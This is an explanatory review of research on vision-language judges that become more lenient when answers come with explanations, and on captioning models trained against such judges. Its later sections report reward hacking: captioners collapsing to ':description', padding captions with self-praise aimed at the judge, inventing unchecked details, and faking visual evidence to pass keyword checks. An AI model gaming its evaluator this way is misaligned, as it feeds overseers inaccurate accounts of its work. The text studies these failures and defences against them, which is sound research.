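The change is much larger when such a judge is used to estimate how good a model is. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of the 180 questions correctly, or 47%. The average judge accepts about 66% of its answers when they stand alone and about 79% when the model's reasoning accompanies them, so the model would appear to improve by 13 percentage points without answering any more questions correctly.

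### Signal detection theory

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have become more lenient. Signal detection theory, applied earlier to informativeness bias, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a jury, where different instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

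The theory treats each verdict as a comparison with a threshold. It assumes that every answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, which we can represent as a number, and that the judge accepts the answer if this number exceeds the threshold. Correct answers tend to produce higher numbers than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. In the standard version, the numbers in each group form a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width.

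Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 if the judge can't tell the groups apart. The criterion, written c, is the distance from the threshold to the point midway between the peaks. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means it leans towards rejecting them. Moving the threshold makes the judge accept more answers in both groups or fewer in both. Only a larger d′ lets it accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

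We can't see the curves or the threshold, but we can calculate both measures from H, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. As before, z gives a position on the normal curve. The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), the same discrimination formula as earlier, and c is −½ [z(H) + z(F)], the earlier measure of leaning with its sign reversed.

Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate signal detection theory with signal and no-signal distributions whose peaks are 2 standard deviations apart, and a threshold 0.5 standard deviations below the midpoint. An observer with this threshold says "yes" to 93% of signals and to 31% of cases with no signal.

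### Calculating the change

The average rates in JUPE give the following results:

1. Without an explanation, judges reject 23.3% of correct answers and 42.4% of wrong ones, so H = 76.7% and F = 57.6%. These convert to z(H) = 0.73 and z(F) = 0.19. Therefore d′ = 0.73 − 0.19 = 0.54 and c = −½ (0.73 + 0.19) = −0.46.
2. With chain of thought, judges reject 11.7% and 28.6%, so H = 88.3% and F = 71.4%. These convert to 1.19 and 0.565. Therefore d′ = 1.19 − 0.565 = 0.625 and c = −½ (1.19 + 0.565) ≈ −0.88.

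The criterion moves by 0.42 towards acceptance, while discriminability (d′) rises by less than 0.1. Greater leniency alone would produce nearly the same rejection rates. If d′ had stayed at 0.54 and only the criterion had moved, judges would have rejected 27% of wrong answers and 13% of correct ones, compared with the actual 28.6% and 11.7%.

Cai and colleagues calculate both measures for each judge and then average them, which gives slightly different figures because z is nonlinear. By their method, chain of thought changes the criterion by −0.45 (95% interval, −0.56 to −0.36) and discriminability by +0.09 (−0.10 to +0.31). Plain explanations change them by −0.39 and +0.04.

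The interval for discriminability includes zero but is wide compared with the starting value of 0.54, so explanations could still make judges somewhat better or slightly worse at telling right from wrong. Separating the two measures also assumes that the bell curves have equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings but not with yes/no verdicts. JUPE's judges give graded ratings, but the published values use only the two rejection rates.

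The low discriminability also explains why accuracy changes so little when the threshold moves. With a d′ of 0.54, even a perfectly placed threshold would make only about 61% of verdicts correct on an evenly split set. The judges are already too lenient before they read any explanation, and their verdicts are so unreliable that moving the threshold further reduces accuracy only slightly. Text-only judges also tend to be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. On JUPE's main set, the corresponding share is 74% without an explanation and 87% with chain of thought.

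An explanation should help a good judge, who can check each claim in it against the picture. The 11 judges tested by Cai and colleagues do use the picture to some extent. Replacing it with a blank image lowered discriminability in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation. But the explanations did not clearly help the judges use the picture better.

### Support for the answer, not length or polish

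The empty explanations control for length. They add a paragraph of confident, analytical prose, yet judges reject slightly more wrong answers, 45.5% compared with 42.4%, and the criterion moves by 0.08 towards rejection. If judges simply rewarded extra text, the criterion would have moved towards acceptance.

The empty paragraph is an imperfect control. Human annotators rated its readability 3.23 out of 5, against an average of 4.75 for the chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations. It also ends with a conclusion drawn "with moderate confidence". Fein and colleagues found that expressing doubt lowers an answer's score in text-only tests, so this phrase could hide a small reward for length, though probably not a large one.

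The borrowed explanations are better written, with a readability of 4.08, and describe specific visual evidence, but for another question. Given these explanations, judges reject 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of correct ones, so the criterion moves by 0.95 towards rejection while discriminability hardly changes. A judge that looked only at the image and the answer would have kept accepting the correct answers. Irrelevant reasoning therefore also misleads judges, but into rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones.

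Cai and colleagues measured how far each explanation supports its answer using a language model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. The average probability that the explanation implied the answer was 0.70 for plain explanations, 0.60 for persuasive ones and 0.49 for chain of thought, compared with 0.03 for borrowed reasoning and 0.002 for the empty paragraph. On simple measures of fluency, reading level and vocabulary, however, the borrowed reasoning was always within or close to the range of the plausible explanations.

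However, more support did not mean a larger effect on the judges. Chain of thought had the lowest probability of the three plausible types but the largest effect. The effect seems to depend on there being some support for this particular answer, but this measure of the support's strength doesn't predict how far the judges will move.

On average, adding rhetoric did not further reduce rejection of wrong answers. The persuasive versions keep the evidence in the chain of thought and add emotional appeals, flattery and similar devices, but they lowered rejection by 12.5 points, compared with 13.8 for the original reasoning. Three models rated how much rhetoric the explanations for each technique contained. Their ratings agreed closely but had almost no correlation with the drop in rejection (0.04 at most in either direction). Whether the model that rewrote the reasoning could see the image also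 made little difference.

Support for an answer can also be visual. In a separate test, each question asked about an object in an everyday scene, and every wrong answer named another object in the picture. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers when they were shown without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with a plain explanation. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the judges rejected 50.3%. The box shows that the object is in the picture, but not that it is the one the question asks about.

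JUPE separates answers from explanations to keep the experiment clean, but many real answers mix the two. Six open judges also rated single responses that combined them. On a scale from 0 to 100, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points when combined with the answer, compared with about 14 when separate. The main results may therefore understate the problem for ordinary long answers.

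### Judges that resist

The averages conceal large differences between judges. The last two columns show how a plain explanation changes each judge's discriminability and criterion.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, alone | With plain explanation | Correct answers rejected, alone | With plain explanation | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% | +0.10 | +0.12 |
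| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% | +0.50 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 19.0% | 4.8% | −0.26 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% | 27.1% | 60.7% | 23.8% | −0.06 | −1.01 |

Qwen3-VL-2B rejects more wrong answers than any other judge when there is no explanation, but it rejects correct answers almost as often. Its verdicts contain little information either way, and adding an explanation changes it from strict to lenient. GPT-5.4 mini has the lowest rejection rate for wrong answers, perhaps because it is judging its own mistakes.

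Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna are the only judges that don't become more lenient with plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes slightly stricter, by 0.11 to 0.12, whether the explanation is plain, reasoned, persuasive or empty, so it seems to react slightly to the presence of text but not to the support in it. It is also the least affected by borrowed reasoning. Some of its resistance may come from additional reasoning, because its lowest reasoning setting is "low", whereas the other Gemini models ran at "minimal" and the GPT models ran with none.

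GPT-5.6 Luna's results are harder to explain. Its discriminability rises with all three plausible types of explanation, as it should if the judge checks the claims against the image. But it also rises by 0.29 with the empty paragraph, which contains no claims to check.

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict does not by itself stop explanations from raising the ratings of wrong answers. Six open judges that wrote out their reasoning first still rated wrong answers about 10 to 12 points out of 100 higher when an explanation came with them, on the usual four-label scale. Their ratings of wrong answers without an explanation also rose when they reasoned first, from 55.5 to 61.9.

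Text-only research found a similar split between weaker and stronger judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess a model's answers to factual questions with and without seeing its reasoning. In one test, where 23.2% of the answers were correct, showing the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 50% to 86%, but lowered it from 29% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

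When shown the reasoning, the stronger judge mainly became stricter rather than more discerning. It rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9% without the reasoning. Its agreement with the true labels still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers were wrong. By the formulas above, its d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 and its criterion rose from −0.37 to +0.64. With only 116 correct answers in the test, the fall in d′ could be chance.

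Tu and colleagues disrupted the fluency of the reasoning by inserting true but irrelevant facts, and nearly all judges then rejected more answers. They conclude that fluency matters as well as factual accuracy. This does not necessarily conflict with JUPE, because the inserted facts are more like JUPE's borrowed explanations than like clumsy prose. In both experiments, judges reacted against material irrelevant to the question.

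### Questions the judges can answer

A judge that can't read a chart has some reason to rely on an explanation of it. To test whether capture depends on this uncertainty, Cai and colleagues made a separate set of easy questions that at most one of their screening models had answered wrongly. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a deliberately false answer to each, with supporting reasoning, and then made the reasoning persuasive.

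When the judges answered these questions themselves, they were right 93.2% of the time. They rejected 83.7% of the false answers that came without an explanation and about 77% of those that came with one. Of the 14 judges, 11 rejected fewer false answers when an explanation was included. The drop is roughly half as large as on the main set, so uncertainty probably accounts for part of the effect there, but not all of it.

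Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet it accepted 13.6% of the false answers when they came with no explanation and 19.8% when they came with a persuasive one. Each time, it accepted an answer that contradicted its own, much as in response anchoring. About two thirds of the acceptances with an explanation would have happened without one. All the answers in this set are false, so the results can't show whether the judges became more lenient or less discerning.

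Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges whose rejection rate did not fall. They also lost at most 4.2 points with plain explanations in the test about objects in everyday scenes, where the eight open judges lost an average of 20.3. Higher accuracy doesn't explain their resistance, since they scored between 90.9% and 93.9% on the easy set, below Flash-Lite.

### Telling the judge to be careful

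Cai and colleagues tested five sentences, each added separately to the judge's instructions, on 10 judges shown persuasive explanations. The most effective told the judge to be conservative in accepting the answer, and the next best told it to determine its own answer before checking the one provided. The last two columns of the table come from applying the formulas to the average rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
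|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, usual instructions | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Explanation, "be conservative" | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Explanation, answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

Cai and colleagues report that these instructions increase the rejection of wrong answers by a relative 25% and 13%. These gains equal 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points. The explanation had lowered the rejection rate by 15.8 points, so judges recover about two fifths and one fifth of the loss.

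They also report that acceptance of correct answers is 11% and 12% higher than without an explanation. That gain comes from the explanation, which raised acceptance from 77.5% to 88.7% before the instructions lowered it to 85.7% and 86.7%. Both instructions mostly move the criterion part of the way back and leave discriminability about the same.

The conservative instruction mainly helped two models. Rejection of wrong answers rose by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and 21.6 for Gemma 3-4B, but by an average of only 2.0 for the other eight judges, and it fell by 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B. The instruction also made Gemma 3-12B reject more correct answers, from 9.8% to 24.8%.

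Asking a judge to answer the question first might help when it can answer correctly but still accepts a false answer. Adding a sentence that asked for this produced a gain of only 3.1 points, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the next instruction told the judge to output only a letter. The judge could not write down its own answer, and most of the closed judges had little or no hidden reasoning in which to work it out.

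Warning judges that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, raised their average rejection rate for wrong answers by less than 1 percentage point. Asking them to summarise the explanation first barely changed the average but had large and opposite effects on individual judges. The rate rose from 15.7% to 31.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and fell from 25.8% to 15.8% for Gemma 3-12B, the model that gained most from the instruction to be conservative.

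## Captioning models trained against model judges

A benchmark measures a judge's bias on a fixed set of answers, but training a captioning model against that judge can turn a mild bias into the dominant pattern in the model's captions.

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, saw this happen with two image captioners they trained with GRPO. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters. One trained against UnifiedReward-2.0, a reward model of the same size, and the other against Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. Under nearly identical instructions, both judges rated captions from 1 to 5 on how well they covered the image, described each object in detail and stayed accurate.

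### Two judges, opposite failures

With UnifiedReward as the judge, captions became steadily shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. Those captions are usually short and mention only the main objects, so the judge learned to score short captions higher.

With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the policy wrote long passages unrelated to the image. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for overly verbose captions but don't identify the cause of that preference. The instructions were almost the same in both cases and included a request for detail, so they can't explain the difference between the two outcomes.

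One of their examples is a Pew Research Center bar chart showing how many Republicans say Donald Trump "fights for what I believe in". The verbose captioner describes it in ten numbered sections, then adds two paragraphs about its own description, which it calls "both factual and insightful" and "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". The judge is instructed to look for coverage, detail and accuracy, and the two added paragraphs attribute all three to the description.

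The praise is undeserved. The caption gives 51% for people aged 50 to 64, while the chart shows 92%. Even without the chart, a reader could see that the caption contradicts itself, because it states that younger groups have lower percentages than older ones but lists 76% and 82% for the younger groups and 51% and 68% for the older ones.

In the JUPE tests by Cai and colleagues, a fixed paragraph of empty analytical prose made judges slightly stricter. Reinforcement learning is a harsher test, because the policy can keep varying its wording until it raises one particular judge's scores. Even so, the praise may be a by-product of the judge's preference for length. Scoring the same caption with and without the two paragraphs would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

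### The verbose captioner still beat the untrained one

Xing and colleagues measured how informative the captions were with Prism, a test in which a text-only language model answers questions about an image from its caption alone. The average covers 11 benchmarks, including ChartQA and InfoVQA, which use charts and infographics, and WeMath, which uses mathematics problems.

| Captioner | ChartQA | InfoVQA | WeMath | Average |
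|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 40.2 | 54.4 | 39.9 |
| Trained against UnifiedReward | 54.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 38.4 |
| Trained against Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.4 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 42.5 |
| CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 |

The verbose captioner beat the untrained model by 2.6 points, with the largest gains on charts and infographics. Its long captions evidently included more of the figures needed to answer the questions, and the text-only model could ignore the self-praise. Prism penalises padding and invented details only when they lead the text-only model to a wrong answer, so the captions could contain a lot of both and still get these scores.

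Xing and colleagues apparently scored the captioner trained against UnifiedReward before its final collapse into writing only ":description", since it lost just 1.5 points on average and its caption for the Pew chart is a full paragraph. That shorter caption also ends with self-praise, for capturing "the specifics of the study's findings in detail".

### Rewarding captions that answer questions

CapRL, the method in the bottom row, replaces the judge's rating with a quiz. Its reward is the accuracy of a text-only language model that answers multiple-choice questions from the caption:

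reward = (1 / N) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

Each r is 1 if the model picks the correct option and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of questions it attempts. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes five questions for each image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then attempts each question four times with the image and four times without it. Xing and colleagues keep the questions that it usually gets right with the image and wrong without it, because otherwise a caption could earn the reward without containing the answer. Training on the discarded questions gave scores 1.1 points lower on average.

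The text-only model also tends to favour certain option letters, so the options appear in a new random order each time. The trained captioner averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with one attempt per caption and 48.4 with four.

In an invented example, a photograph of a harbour has four questions, each asked once:

1. The caption gives the number of boats, the colour of the largest boat and what a fisherman is holding, but it doesn't mention the wording of a sign. The text-only model answers three of the four questions correctly, so the reward is 0.75.
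2. The policy adds "A grey cat is asleep on the pier". There is no cat. No question asks about one, so the reward is still 0.75.
3. The policy guesses what the sign says. If the guess is right, the reward rises to 1. If it is wrong, the reward stays at 0.75, because a wrong answer and a missing answer both earn nothing.

This rule therefore doesn't penalize wrong guesses, as in an exam without negative marking. A guess that is right 30% of the time raises the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The policy has no access to the questions, so any detail it has read correctly might be tested. This discourages it from replacing true claims with false ones, but not from adding uncertain claims.

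The quiz also has very few questions. Training with one question per image raised the average on those five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and training with three added only another 0.5. One question is enough to teach the policy to cover more of the image, because the question could be about any part of it, but it leaves nearly every other claim in the caption unchecked.

The Prism test closely resembles this reward. In both, a text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers questions from captions, though the test uses a version with extra fine-tuning. CapRL's average of 48.3, the same as that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B without this training, therefore partly measures how well the policy learned the task it trained on.

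Another experiment used a test less closely related to the reward. Xing and colleagues used the trained captioner to write new captions for two existing image collections, then pretrained new vision-language models on them. These models see the image when they answer. Across 12 benchmarks, replacing the original captions raised the average score from 56.7 to 58.7 for one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. The new captions were evidently more useful as training data, although the experiment didn't measure how many errors they contained.

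### What CapRL++ changes

The follow-up by Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), *CapRL++*, extends the method to video and adds two terms to the reward. One checks that timestamps in video captions have a valid format and are in order. The other concerns length:

- A caption of up to 2,048 tokens gets the full length reward of 1.
- Between 2,048 and 3,072 tokens the reward falls in a straight line, so a caption of 2,560 tokens gets 0.5.
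- A longer caption gets 0.

LLaVA-RLHF penalized every token, but this rule penalizes only very long captions. Yang and colleagues needed it because the quiz also favors longer captions. The text-only model is more likely to find the answer in a caption that covers more of the scene, so captions kept growing during training. Without the length term, more than 30% of outputs hit the generation limit. With it, caption length settled into a stable range, and the captions scored about as well on several video benchmarks.

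The new terms don't check whether a claim is true. On a set of image captioning tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 after training, while its factuality, a measure of how accurate the claims are, rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. Captions that make more claims at about the same accuracy also contain more false ones.

Accuracy fell for video. The table compares Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training. Recall is the share of reference details that the caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption's details that a judge accepts.

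| Test | Recall, before | After | Precision, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to real errors, which are more likely in longer captions, and partly to true details that the shorter references leave out. The second explanation is weaker for Dream-1K, where precision fell by 7.1 points even though they had already replaced the references with denser ones and relaxed the matching.

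In the video experiments, training Qwen3-VL-4B against a model judge raised its Prism average from 41.2 to 44.7, compared with 47.5 for CapRL++. As with images, optimising a judge's score still produced more informative captions than no training.

### Checking the caption's own claims

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a captioning policy with a reward based only on questions. Late in training, the reward kept rising while the correctness of the captions dropped markedly. They suggest that the policy had learned to answer the questions while inventing details that no question covered.

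Their reward therefore has two parts. Completeness is the share of questions that a model can answer from the caption, much as in CapRL, with questions written by four different vision-language models to cover more of the image. For correctness, they split the caption into separate claims, and a vision-language model looks at the image and gives each one a score from 0 to 1. The total is

reward = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness

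with α = 0.05. As printed, the formula gives correctness 95% of the weight. Tang and colleagues explain the low value of α by the rarity of hallucinations.

Suppose the harbour caption makes three true claims and answers three of the four questions. Its reward is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.99. Adding the cat lowers correctness to 0.75 and the total reward to 0.75. Guessing at the sign is no longer worthwhile either. A correct guess would raise the reward by only about 0.01, while a wrong one would lower it by about 0.24 if the checking model detected the error.

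GRPO only compares captions of the same image, so when most of them contain no detected errors, even a small difference in completeness can decide which one training favours. This may keep the policy from producing captions with very little detail, despite the heavy weight on correctness.

Tang and colleagues tested their captioner and CapRL's in the same way, alongside the models that each had started from:

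| Captioner | Correctness of claims | Questions answered from the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| CapRL, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 70.2 | 50.1 |
| CCCaption, trained from Qwen3-VL-2B | 70.6 | 52.8 |

The CCCaption paper describes CapRL's 0.9-point drop in correctness as a significant increase in hallucination, but the drop is small, and Yang and colleagues measured a 1.2-point rise with a similar test. The safest reading is that CapRL's training greatly increased coverage and changed the accuracy of individual claims very little. CCCaption avoids the drop, but it gains only 0.4 points in correctness, starts from a different model, and gains less coverage.

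In tests that trained with one part of the reward at a time, rewarding only correctness reduced coverage far more than rewarding only completeness reduced correctness. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the correctness reward alone raised the correctness score from 82.3 to 83.6 but cut the share of questions answered from 50.2% to 40.5%. The policy seems to have avoided errors by leaving things out. The completeness reward alone lowered correctness only to 81.9, and using both rewards gave a correctness score of 83.1 with 55.3% of questions answered. On ChartQA, the completeness reward alone raised correctness by 1.3 points.

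The correctness check examines at most five claims per caption. If a caption made 40 claims and the five were chosen at random, the check would miss a single invented claim seven times out of eight. Qwen3-VL-2B checks the claims, and the policy starts from the same model, so the checker may share the policy's misreadings, as Sun and colleagues suspected with LLaVA-RLHF. Tang and colleagues describe their captions as longer and more detailed, but their main results don't include average lengths.

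### Comparing a caption with a reference

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a captioning policy on a single score from Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a far stronger model than the judges Xing and colleagues used. The judge rated captions from 0 to 10, under instructions to penalise hallucination more than omission and not to reward length or flowery style. The policy soon earned high scores by writing much shorter captions. Hallucinations fell and missing facts rose, most of all when the judge had no reference caption to compare with.

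Part of the reason is that a false claim appears in the caption, where the judge can check it, but nothing in the caption points to an omission. In the same paper, the judge counted errors in one set of captions with and without a human-written reference. It found an average of 0.80 missing facts and 1.52 hallucinations per caption with the reference, and 0.44 and 0.97 without it. A policy that leaves out a detail therefore has a good chance of avoiding a penalty, especially if the judge has been instructed to treat omissions more leniently.

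The alternative reward in *ClaimDiff-RL* asks the judge for a list of differences instead of a rating. The judge receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption, also by Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. For each difference, it checks the image, decides which caption is right, and gives every error a severity. Matters of style get a weight of 1, omissions 1.25, and false claims 1.6. Let D be the number of differences, E the total weight of the policy's errors and E_ref that of the reference's errors. The paper tests two rewards:

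own-errors reward = 1 − E / (1.6 × D)

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (E − E_ref) / (1.6 × D)

The reference may itself be wrong, so the policy doesn't lose points for disagreeing with it when the image supports the policy.

Suppose the judge finds three differences between two captions of the harbour. The policy's caption leaves out the sign (1.25), the reference miscounts the boats (1.6), and the captions describe the weather differently but are both right. The own-errors reward is 1 − 1.25 / 4.8 = 0.74, and the relative reward is 0.54. If the policy's caption also invents the cat, there are four differences, E rises to 2.85, and the rewards fall to 0.55 and 0.40. This method can penalise an invention that no quiz question would have covered, because the invention is a difference between the captions.

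Extra detail can still reduce the penalty. If the policy adds four true observations that the reference lacks, D rises from four to eight and the own-errors reward goes back up to 0.78, even though the caption still mentions the cat. The relative reward rises even more if the judge counts each of those observations as an omission by the reference. This fits the training results, in which the relative reward produced the longest captions. Captions in the study typically had 150 to 300 words.

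The next table shows results on CAPability, a separate captioning benchmark. All the policies started from the same model, a version of Qwen3-VL-32B fine-tuned on Gemini-generated captions.

| Reward | Average score | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Differences, own errors | 69.3 | 45.6 |
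| Differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |

The severity weights work as a dial between inventing and omitting. On 160 images with human-written captions, the relative reward gave these average counts per caption:

| Weights for style, omission and false claim | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Separating the two kinds of error let the developers see the trade-off between the two and choose how to balance them, but did not remove it.

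The reward is also designed to discourage evasive captions. A policy can avoid a definite error by writing "possibly a ferry" or "a ferry or a yacht", so the instructions count such hedging as an error whenever the image is clear. A further penalty multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of a perfect one, so a short caption that makes no definite claims can't automatically get full reward.

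Gemini-3-Pro-Preview both scored captions in training and counted errors in the final evaluation, so the policy could have learned to write captions that score well with this judge in particular. Three experts reviewed about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. But its error counts per caption had a rank correlation with GPT-5.2's of only 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts.

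### The reference as a witness

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, also use a reference caption, which they call a witness, with the image as the adjudicator. A reward model looks for facts that the reference mentions and the policy's caption omits, and for places where the two contradict each other. It checks each of these against the image, then gives the caption three scores from 0 to 10:

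reward = 0.05 × correctness + 0.04 × completeness + 0.01 × text quality

The text-quality score covers fluency and conciseness. It also penalises remarks such as "all elements have been described", the kind of self-praise that the captioner trained against Qwen2.5-VL-3B had produced.

Lu and colleagues analyse the reward with a simple model. An image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the policy's caption gets e facts wrong. The reward catches an error only if the reference mentions that fact, so the chance that every error escapes is

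(N − m) / N × (N − m − 1) / (N − 1) × …, with one factor for each error

With N = 100 and m = 20, a single error goes undetected 80% of the time, and five errors all go undetected 32% of the time. If the reference mentions 50 facts instead, those chances fall to 50% and 3%. Under these assumptions, the best caption for any m is one that states every fact correctly. A poor reference slows learning but doesn't change that goal, so a policy can become better than the references it trains on.

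The conclusion depends on the reference mentioning facts at random. Real captions tend to favour the main objects, and if every reference omits the background, errors there will never be penalised. The model also treats each error as a wrong version of a real fact, such as a blue boat described as red, so it doesn't cover invented objects. If a caption mentions a cat that doesn't exist and the reference doesn't mention cats, the two don't contradict each other. The correctness score could therefore miss the invention, though a reward model that sees the image might still detect it.

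Lu and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B and used its own captions as the first references. For a second round, they trained the original model again with references written by the policy from the first round. They also repeated the first round with parts of the reward missing:

| Training | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| Full reward, round one | 74.0 | 81.5 |
| Without the correctness score | 73.3 | 76.0 |
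| Without the completeness score | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| Without the reference caption | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| Without the image | 73.8 | 81.4 |
| Full reward, round two | 74.2 | 86.4 |

Without the correctness score, captions covered more of the image but were no more accurate than before training. This supports scoring errors separately.

More surprisingly, coverage and factuality were almost as good when the reward model saw only the two captions as they were with the full reward. When it saw the image but no reference, training improved neither measure. The image mattered somewhat more on another benchmark, where hiding it lowered recall from 58.8 to 56.5, but hiding the reference still did more harm. Most of the improvement evidently came from comparing the two captions. This may be because a model repeats true details from one caption to the next more reliably than invented ones, so agreement with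 another caption is a fair sign that a detail is true.

CapRL's captioner scored 63.8 for factuality in the same comparison, far below the 80.5 that Yang and colleagues report for their image captioner on a metric of the same name. CapRL also started from a smaller and older model than VCap did, and Lu and colleagues don't give a score for that model. These figures are useful for comparing captioners within one paper, but they may depend too much on the choice of images and checking model to be compared between papers.

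A human evaluation on 500 images compared the round-two captioner with four larger models. A judge model flagged possible omissions and errors by comparing each caption with the other four, and people confirmed or rejected each one. Because of these repeated comparisons, the same mistake could count more than once.

| Captioner | Words per caption | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
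| VCap, 8B | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 |

VCap's captions were three to four times as long as the others and had the fewest omissions. They had about 12% more confirmed errors than Seed 2.0 Pro's captions, which were a third as long, but fewer than those of the other three models. Longer captions therefore don't necessarily have proportionally more errors. However, the evaluation may undercount VCap's errors, because people checked only the errors the judge had flagged, and the judge may have missed invented details in the additional thousand words. Seed 2.0 Pro's captions omitted almost as little in 497 words as VCap's did in 1,511.

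The reward matched people's ranking of two captions for the same image only 61.1% of the time, counting ties as agreement. Even this weak signal improved the policy, because training averages it over many captions, but any consistent bias in the judgments that differed from people's would also add up.

### Fabricated visual evidence

A policy can also invent the visual evidence it gives for an answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewards based on checking this evidence for keywords increased hacking relative to rewards that took the answer into account. Using a model judge to check the evidence's meaning reduced hacking.

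A keyword check is easy to exploit because it tests for words instead of claims. If the expected words are "sign" and "harbour", the caption "The sign says the harbour is closed" passes even when the sign in the photograph says it is open.
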